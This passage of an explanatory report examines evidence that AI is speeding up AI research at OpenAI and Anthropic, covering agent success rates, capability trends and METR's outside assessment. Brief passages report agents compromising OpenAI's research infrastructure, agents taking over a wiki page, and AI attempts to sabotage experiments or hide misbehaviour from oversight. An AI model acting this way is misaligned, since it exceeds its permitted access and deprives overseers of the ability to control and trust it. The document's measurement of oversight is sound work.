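This suggests that people still choose the direction of research, as OpenAI says they do. But a share of tokens is a poor measure of influence. The code for an experiment can take thousands of lines, while advice to abandon it takes one sentence. Even if AI began to make the most important decisions, planning might still be a tiny share of its output.

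Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but the company's compute also grew a lot. If a company doubles its chips, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size with no help from AI. Researchers may also run more experiments because they choose them less carefully. The number of experiments per researcher at a fixed level of compute, along with how many led to an adopted improvement, would be much better evidence of AI's effect.

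Researchers at OpenAI also ask each other for less help. They post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for troubleshooting experiments. One of those teams has stopped holding them. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people.

The drop in questions is small but fairly convincing evidence, because researchers have no obvious reason to stop asking colleagues unless they can get answers elsewhere. Better infrastructure or documentation could also have reduced the questions. If agents are answering them, they save time for both the researchers and the experts, who can go back to improving the systems, though it is unclear how much. The drop also doesn't show that the agents' answers are always right.

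### Finished tasks and the "research intern"

Agents' task success rates are closer to research output than their running times are. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

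A session counts as a success if another Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The judge can make mistakes, and it cannot detect a bug that appears a month later. The tasks also change over time. Engineers may give Claude harder problems as they come to trust it, which lowers the success rate, or learn to avoid the requests it handles badly, which raises it. Johnston and colleagues found a similar shift toward longer tasks among individual Codex users. The share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold during 2026.

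A 76% success rate still leaves people with plenty of work. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed without correction is 0.76^5, or about 25%. At the earlier rate of 26%, that chance was about 0.1%. Steady improvement on single tasks can therefore make long projects possible quite suddenly.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome, which is sensible for accuracy but probably gives more weight to tasks such as fixing a crash than to interpreting a puzzling result.

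In November 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, named for the uneven performance of the company's agents. Udinmwen reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a model after training. These differences don't show in an average success rate, and the weakest area may limit a project.

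OpenAI bases its claim to have built an automated research intern on its own measurements. The company defines the intern as working under human direction, so the claim can hold even if people intervene often. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help people may give, so it is hard to tell what result would have counted as a failure.

Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The evidence makes it plausible that, when the task is clear, agents do much of what a junior researcher does. An outside evaluator could test the claim properly by drawing tasks at random from researchers' actual plans, fixing in advance how much help the agents get, and grading the results.

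### Records that would show more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this shift. Besides the pace of progress, the metrics are meant to track the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow if AI produces work faster than people can check it, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can shrink if AI makes fewer mistakes or helps with the checking.

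One of their metrics is capital's share of research spending:

compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending

As AI takes over work from people, this share should rise. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on compute, a share of 75%. If it spends another $1 billion on running research agents, the share rises to 80%. But the share would rise by the same amount if the company spent that money on a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. If agents working for its own staff use a growing part of the total, automation is a more likely explanation for the rise.

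They would also use software to track how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to directing agents and reviewing their work would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent on review would show how much oversight people carry out. The software would not record time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and employees may object to having their screens monitored.

Chan and colleagues want a description and severity rating for each incident in which an AI system tries to subvert research, such as by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour, along with an account of how the company detected it. A rising count of incidents could mean that systems behave worse, that people use them more, or that monitoring has improved. The count would also leave out any incidents that the systems successfully concealed.

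The table compares several of the metrics with what Anthropic reported in June and OpenAI in September and November 2026.

| Metric | A way it can mislead | What the companies' reports include |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on productivity | People misjudge their own speed | Both include them |
| Researchers' use of time | Time spent is not output | OpenAI since November, but not Anthropic |
| Capital's share of research spending | Rises with larger training runs | OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs; neither gives the full share |
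| Breakdown of compute by use | More efficient methods change it too | OpenAI shows part of its training compute; neither gives a full breakdown |
| Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Reviewers may miss errors | Anthropic's test on past bugs, but no defect rate |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | AI may hide them | OpenAI describes some incidents, but gives no rate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it | No systematic survey from either |
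| Actions AI may take without approval | Practice may differ from the rules | No list from either |

OpenAI has published more usage records than Anthropic, but the largest gaps in both companies' records concern oversight. Descriptions of individual incidents are useful, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents go unreported. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which led it to pause some training. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident.

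Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and benchmark results as low in commercial sensitivity. They rate the breakdown of compute and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive. The companies mostly publish the less sensitive data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

Even a complete set of metrics could give little warning of a sudden speedup in research, because most of them measure automation that has already happened. If AI did everything except choose research directions, the metrics might show almost complete automation while people still limited the pace of progress. Automating that last step could then speed up research dramatically but would barely change the metrics.

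Readers may also question figures from companies that sell the tools. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat model releases and accompanying documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors. OpenAI has used its research figures in this way in *The work now within reach*, which discusses what customers can gain from more capable models and repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example.

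The companies' commercial motive is a good reason to distrust their choice of headline numbers, but the numbers may still be accurate. Both companies also published unflattering results, such as the frequent human interventions at OpenAI and the review bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its usage metrics. Companies may also have reasons to understate automation, since Chan and colleagues point out that high figures could lead governments to intervene.

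Outsiders need access to the underlying records to check for either kind of bias. Anthropic gave METR access in the autumn of 2026, but when METR published its assessment in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers.

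## Capability trends and the outside assessment at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research at a company, its models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers can look for this in test scores, without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. They need a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line and faster progress makes a steeper one. They also need a way to tell a real change in slope from noise. Progress speeds up around 2024 in the public record and in late 2025 in Anthropic's own record. METR, which saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, thinks the company is now improving its models about twice as fast as before.

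### Two scales for capability

The percentage of questions a model gets right is a poor long-run measure, because good models get close to 100% on any fixed test and then have no room to improve. METR's time horizon measures models in human working time instead. In the method that METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, skilled people do a set of tasks and METR records how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

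chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

The curve can be quite flat. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour at 80%. Those figures imply a k of about 0.53, at which the model would fail about 6% of five-minute tasks and complete about 26% of 100-hour ones. So a model with a 14-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish a task that takes two days of work.

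Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore grew tenfold in the first 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months, and 18-fold in the next 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Proper fits to many models agree with this rough calculation. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses METR's updated data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. Other accounts give four months, or eightfold growth a year.

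The newest measurements are the noisiest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the interval runs from almost no improvement to a 13-fold one. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed the human completion time for many of them instead of measuring it.

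Time horizons could also start to grow faster even if research doesn't speed up. Todd describes a common argument that an AI system which has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to keep going for several months, so each doubling would be easier than the last. One reader replied that people don't work like this, since a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project that lasts years.

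The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit such as hours. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, as examiners do when different students sit different papers. Epoch AI uses the following formula for a related index of mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. A model that is already four units above the difficulty goes from 98.2% to 99.3% with the same improvement. Once a model is far above most of the available questions, its score says little about how far.

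Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or about 18 a year, and by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year. These two rates are too close to show a clear acceleration, and two models are too few to measure a slope, especially when one has just set a record.

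### Testing for a change of pace

A curve that is free to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is one of the shapes it can take. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers therefore judged curves by their predictions. They fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date, used each to predict scores over the following six months, and measured the average error. Then they added one more observation and repeated the procedure. The curves represent three kinds of history:

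| Kind of trend | Curves | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One straight line | Never changes |
| Broken | Two straight lines | Changes once, then stays steady |
| Accelerating | Quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbolic and a slower logarithmic form | Keeps rising |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, like the simplest model of an intelligence explosion with r above 1.

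Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It had on the first three. The best predictor across those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

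More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in values for the days between record-setting models, and the main results didn't change. But on each individual measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the broken line. The data therefore show that the pace rose, but not whether it rose once or is still rising, which is the difference that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

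WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning.

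This break is weak evidence for the feedback loop. It came in 2024, when AI agents were still not good enough at coding to have done much of the research behind it. A new training method is enough to explain the break.

### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, from both internal and public benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen in a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored roughly 161 in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 scored about 153. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

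Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores, and the result depended heavily on where the second line began. If it began at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Few models came after either starting point, so Mythos Preview largely determined the new slope. Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

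Todd considered several explanations. Mythos Preview could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a period of lagging on Epoch's index. The company could also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since the model cost about five times as much to use and was probably about five times as large. A jump of that kind brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Todd found these explanations more plausible than a sudden gain in general agent skills or AI speeding up Anthropic's research threefold. Anthropic likewise credited human research for the gains it could identify.

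People also disagreed about whether there had been a jump. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, which had been rising faster since 2024. But those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own AECI scores, so they were not a separate measurement. Anthropic had also set the scale by giving 130 points to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made its numbers slightly too high. This affects comparisons with other companies' models but not the acceleration, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the ratio between two slopes.

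The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the sceptics some support. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was back on the earlier trend line. But Opus models belong to a smaller size class, so this doesn't rule out a faster trend among the largest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone were compatible with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace afterwards. Settling the question required scores for later models, several of which Anthropic had not released.

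### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got those scores. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research, and forecasts for a future model.

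Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated them by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. This date is also better for studying the feedback loop, because a model can start helping with its successor as soon as staff have it. Public launch dates come later, and if companies start to hold models back for longer, relying on those dates will make progress look slower than it is.

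Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so its assessment relies on scores that Anthropic measured. METR could question the staff who produced the scores, but it couldn't test the models on new tasks to see whether the gains also appeared outside the company's benchmarks.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, though METR got more access than it had expected and kept sole control over its methods and conclusions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

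METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The assessment was much more independent than a company's report on itself, but METR still depended on Anthropic for nearly all the evidence it saw.

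### How much faster

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rate increased from about 15 points a year to about 29.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It assumes METR chose the right models and the right formula for turning benchmark results into points. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

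The measured acceleration depends partly on how the analysis spaces tasks by difficulty. Suppose that three models released a year apart score 130, 145 and 175, so progress was twice as fast in the second year as in the first. The gap between the second and third models depends on how much harder the new benchmarks are than the old ones. This is hard to estimate because few models can score on the new benchmarks without getting nearly everything right on the old. If the hard tasks are closer together than the first analysis assumed, the third model might score only 160, which would remove the acceleration without changing the models' order. METR's low estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no change of pace, so the benchmark evidence alone doesn't establish a large acceleration.

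When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations and does not choose between them. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

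METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The table lists the estimates.

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Factor | Uncertainty or range |
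|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8, from errors in the scores |
| AECI, other modelling choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising |

The company's private figures point the same way. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

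The unreleased models are the most important evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off, later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher level, but they improved faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph using only the largest model family at each date, and finds that a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On that reading, Anthropic is now gaining about 25 points a year, compared with 29 in METR's main estimate, so the acceleration is smaller but still lasting.

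METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, which counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations for Mythos Preview. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, though it is much less sure of this than that the acceleration is real.

### The choice of baseline

Acceleration here is the new pace of progress divided by the old one, so a slower old pace makes it larger. If Anthropic's models would normally have gained 20 points a year instead of about 15, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 1.45. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was comparatively slow, and that this could have raised METR's estimate.

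*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous user nostalgebraist opened in 2024, builds on this to give a different account of the whole record. In this account, the faster trend on Epoch's index in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in public models on Epoch's ordinary index.

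Each company seems to have doubled its pace of progress only once. If the industry had sped up in 2024 through new training methods and again in 2025 through AI assistance, the leading company should now be progressing about four times as fast as before 2024. So nostalgebraist asks why the bend in Anthropic's trend should not be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year late.

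This is a serious alternative, and METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend. The argument therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training later, which outsiders can't check. The two companies' slopes are also hard to compare precisely, because each estimate depends on a few noisy scores.

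The baseline could be too fast as well as too slow. Anthropic's staff had Claude Code from February 2025, so AI may already have been helping during the last months of the baseline period. If so, the acceleration compared with research that used no AI would be larger than METR's figure.

More time should make the explanations easier to tell apart. Adopting a better training method can double the pace once but gives no reason to expect further acceleration, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should increase the pace again. METR had only about a year of data from after October 2025, which is enough to compare two straight lines but gives little statistical power to detect a curve in the second one.

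### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which can be graded. AECI consists of such tasks because a benchmark needs a score, so it leaves out most of the work that requires research taste.

A company's benchmark scores can also improve more than its models' abilities. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists overfitting among METR's cautions. If Anthropic trained recent models on material that resembled the tests more closely than before, AECI would rise faster without an equal improvement in performance on real work. Scores are also approaching the maximum on the benchmarks, so small differences near the top of each test increasingly affect the estimated slope.

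Two weeks after the assessment, METR published a wider set of tests on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

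*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI. Six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them lead its capabilities index.

These results show how good the models are, but not how quickly they are improving. A model that produces no useful evaluations scores zero, and a model half as capable would also score zero. Judgement could be improving quickly from a low level, or hardly at all. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would have to repeat the tasks with several generations of models, and some of the scores would have to be above zero.

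*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares rates using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. It estimates time horizons from scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

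The 33-fold gap is partly due to the extrapolation, because METR had not measured horizons that long. As the models improve, staff may also be giving agents harder problems, as at Anthropic. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a twofold acceleration on AECI means a twofold acceleration in everything a model can do.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could state its main conclusions freely but had to leave out some of the evidence, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

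Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

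Anthropic's reason for removing material is plausible. A precise account of which methods had improved training, and by how much, would be valuable to rivals, and publishing it would undermine the document's safety purpose if it helped the whole industry accelerate. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence about the pace of research, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a commercial interest in how the results looked. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and commented that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

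Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, argue about the baseline and redraw the graph, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, but they have to take METR's word for everything else. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but the hidden evidence did not change the central estimate much, since the public analysis gives 1.9 and the team's judgement is about 2. Its main effect was probably to make the team more confident. Some modelling choices give estimates as low as 1.1, which would normally leave an evaluator unsure whether there had been much acceleration at all, and most of METR's team was not that unsure.

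METR's assessment deserves considerable trust because it published its conflicts of interest, the disagreement within its team and the reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It also criticised the redactions, despite acknowledging that doing so could make it lose access to AI companies in future and that it therefore had a reason to be mild. The more serious limitation is that the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Other researchers might have interpreted the same data differently. Lorica (2026) lists these restrictions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers the central finding significant. METR's estimate remains the only one of a leading company's pace by outsiders who have seen the scores of its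 unreleased models.

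## How much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether it will compound

A company's models can start improving twice as fast without any help from AI. Anthropic might have trained on more chips, run more experiments, hired faster or had a few very good ideas. If the doubling is real, its cause affects whether progress is likely to keep accelerating, because a good idea speeds it up once, while AI can help more with every new model and might keep pushing the pace up.

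### The possible causes

Anthropic's computing power has grown rapidly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the old trend already included rapid growth in compute, so compute explains an acceleration only if it began to grow faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

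The same reasoning applies to hiring. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. Cotra also doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up research this much, since ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

Human ideas are the better-supported explanation, at least for the early part of the speed-up. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, the model that brought the jump in its scores. It said they had worked without significant help from AI, because the models they had were from an earlier, weaker generation. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least back up in public, because the details were sensitive. The statement covers only one model, and Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview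 to build later ones.

Lorica reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 AECI points a year and now gain about 29. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 14 points, they would gain about 18 points a year without it, or 1.2 times the old pace.

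The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, so outsiders can't check them. The finding seems to have surprised METR, though. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

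### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

AI has to make a company's researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace at which the company's models improve, and Cotra estimates how much more.

Faster researchers raise the algorithmic part of effective compute but not training compute. Suppose that a fraction s of the old growth (measured in logarithms) came from algorithms. If training compute stays on its old trend, doubling the total growth rate requires algorithms to improve

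1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old growth and 3 times if they supplied half. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Algorithmic progress also requires experiments, which need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute are about equally important, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of each. If research compute stays on its old trend, going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

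Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute were enough to offset the rising difficulty. Maintaining a faster pace requires research labour to grow faster too. Hiring has not sped up, so the uplift from AI has to keep increasing to stop progress from slowing. Cotra guesses that after several months of this the uplift may need to be about 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower. The informal staff polls gave a similar average, but they are only weak support for her guess.

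The result depends heavily on s, the share of the old growth that came from algorithms, which is poorly known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. If algorithms supplied only a third of the old growth, they would have to improve 4 times as fast, which would take 16 times the labour. If they supplied 80%, they would have to improve 2.25 times as fast, with about 5 times the labour.

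In April, Anthropic was much more pessimistic about how much uplift speeds up progress, estimating that making overall progress twice as fast would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, or about 40-fold. If the speed of progress is proportional to uplift^a, then 40^a = 2, and a is about 0.19. A tenfold uplift would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. For AI to account for 80% of a doubling in speed, uplift would have to be more than twentyfold. Anthropic's April estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's attribution, unless uplift is now far higher than even staff have reported in polls.

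METR's small pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

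That figure compares two models, so it leaves out any benefit of Opus 4.6 over no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. This is well short of 10 times, although Anthropic's staff have stronger internal models. AI is also unusually well suited to speeding up code, so the gain across a researcher's whole job is probably smaller.

### The part played by research compute

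*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the company's speed-up. When AI lets researchers test ideas faster, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to the uplift. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out.

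Tadepalli uses the same Greenblatt formula as Kwa, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If algorithmic progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before and research compute has stayed on trend, labour must be 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3, times what it would otherwise have been. If research compute has instead doubled relative to its trend, it contributes a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, of the speed-up. Labour then has to contribute only a factor of 1.83, which requires about 3 times as much labour as there would otherwise have been.

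The table extends this calculation. Its last column splits METR's 80% between AI labour and research compute in proportion to the logarithms of their contributions, because the contributions are multiplied together.

| Research compute, relative to trend | Uplift needed | Labour's part of the 2.5-fold rise | AI labour's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times | 100% | 80% |
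| 1.5 times | 3.8 times | 80% | 64% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 66% | 53% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 55% | 44% |

AI's share falls below half only if research compute has grown almost as much as AI's uplift. Tadepalli assumes that compute grew fully in proportion, as in the bottom row, and says the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

Whether Anthropic did this is disputed. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that labour growth has accelerated but compute growth has not. If that is true of research compute, the top row applies. Total spending cannot settle this, because it covers training runs and serving customers as well as experiments. If a company's total compute stayed on trend while the share for experiments rose from 20% to 40%, its research compute would double relative to trend.

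The highest estimates of uplift are hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's assumption. If researchers were 12 times as productive and research compute had also risen 12-fold relative to trend, research would be 12 times as fast under the formula. That is far more than the doubling in overall progress requires, even if ideas are somewhat harder to find. Either the staff polls greatly overstate uplift, or research compute has risen much less relative to trend than productivity has.

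The middle rows of the table, which combine an uplift of 3 or 4 with a moderate increase in research compute, look more plausible. They fit METR's pilot and need neither a tenfold uplift nor an equally large shift of chips toward experiments. However, the table doesn't account for Anthropic having already used up the easier ideas, which would raise the uplift needed in every row.

### Whether the extra chips belong to the loop

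Suppose Anthropic doubled its research compute only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run. We could then fairly attribute the whole speed-up to AI, since Anthropic wouldn't have moved the chips to research without it. But the chips also contributed, because progress would slow without them, even with the same AI. METR and Tadepalli could therefore agree about everything that happened and still attribute different shares of the speed-up to AI.

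It is reasonable to count compute that Anthropic added in response to AI as part of AI's contribution when explaining how the company sped up in 2026. But that compute is an outside input, so it has to be counted separately when judging whether AI could keep accelerating progress by itself.

A company can also get more research compute by moving chips from other uses, but only for a while. If experiments use 20% of its chips, it can double that share twice, to 40% and then 80%, which would leave few chips for training models or serving customers. To double its research compute again, it would have to buy more chips.

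Buying chips can be part of a wider loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. But this loop depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so it will probably run more slowly than a software-only loop, and it would be easier to interrupt. Tadepalli concludes that if research compute plays a large role, the case for regulations that restrict it is stronger.

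### Whether the pace will keep rising

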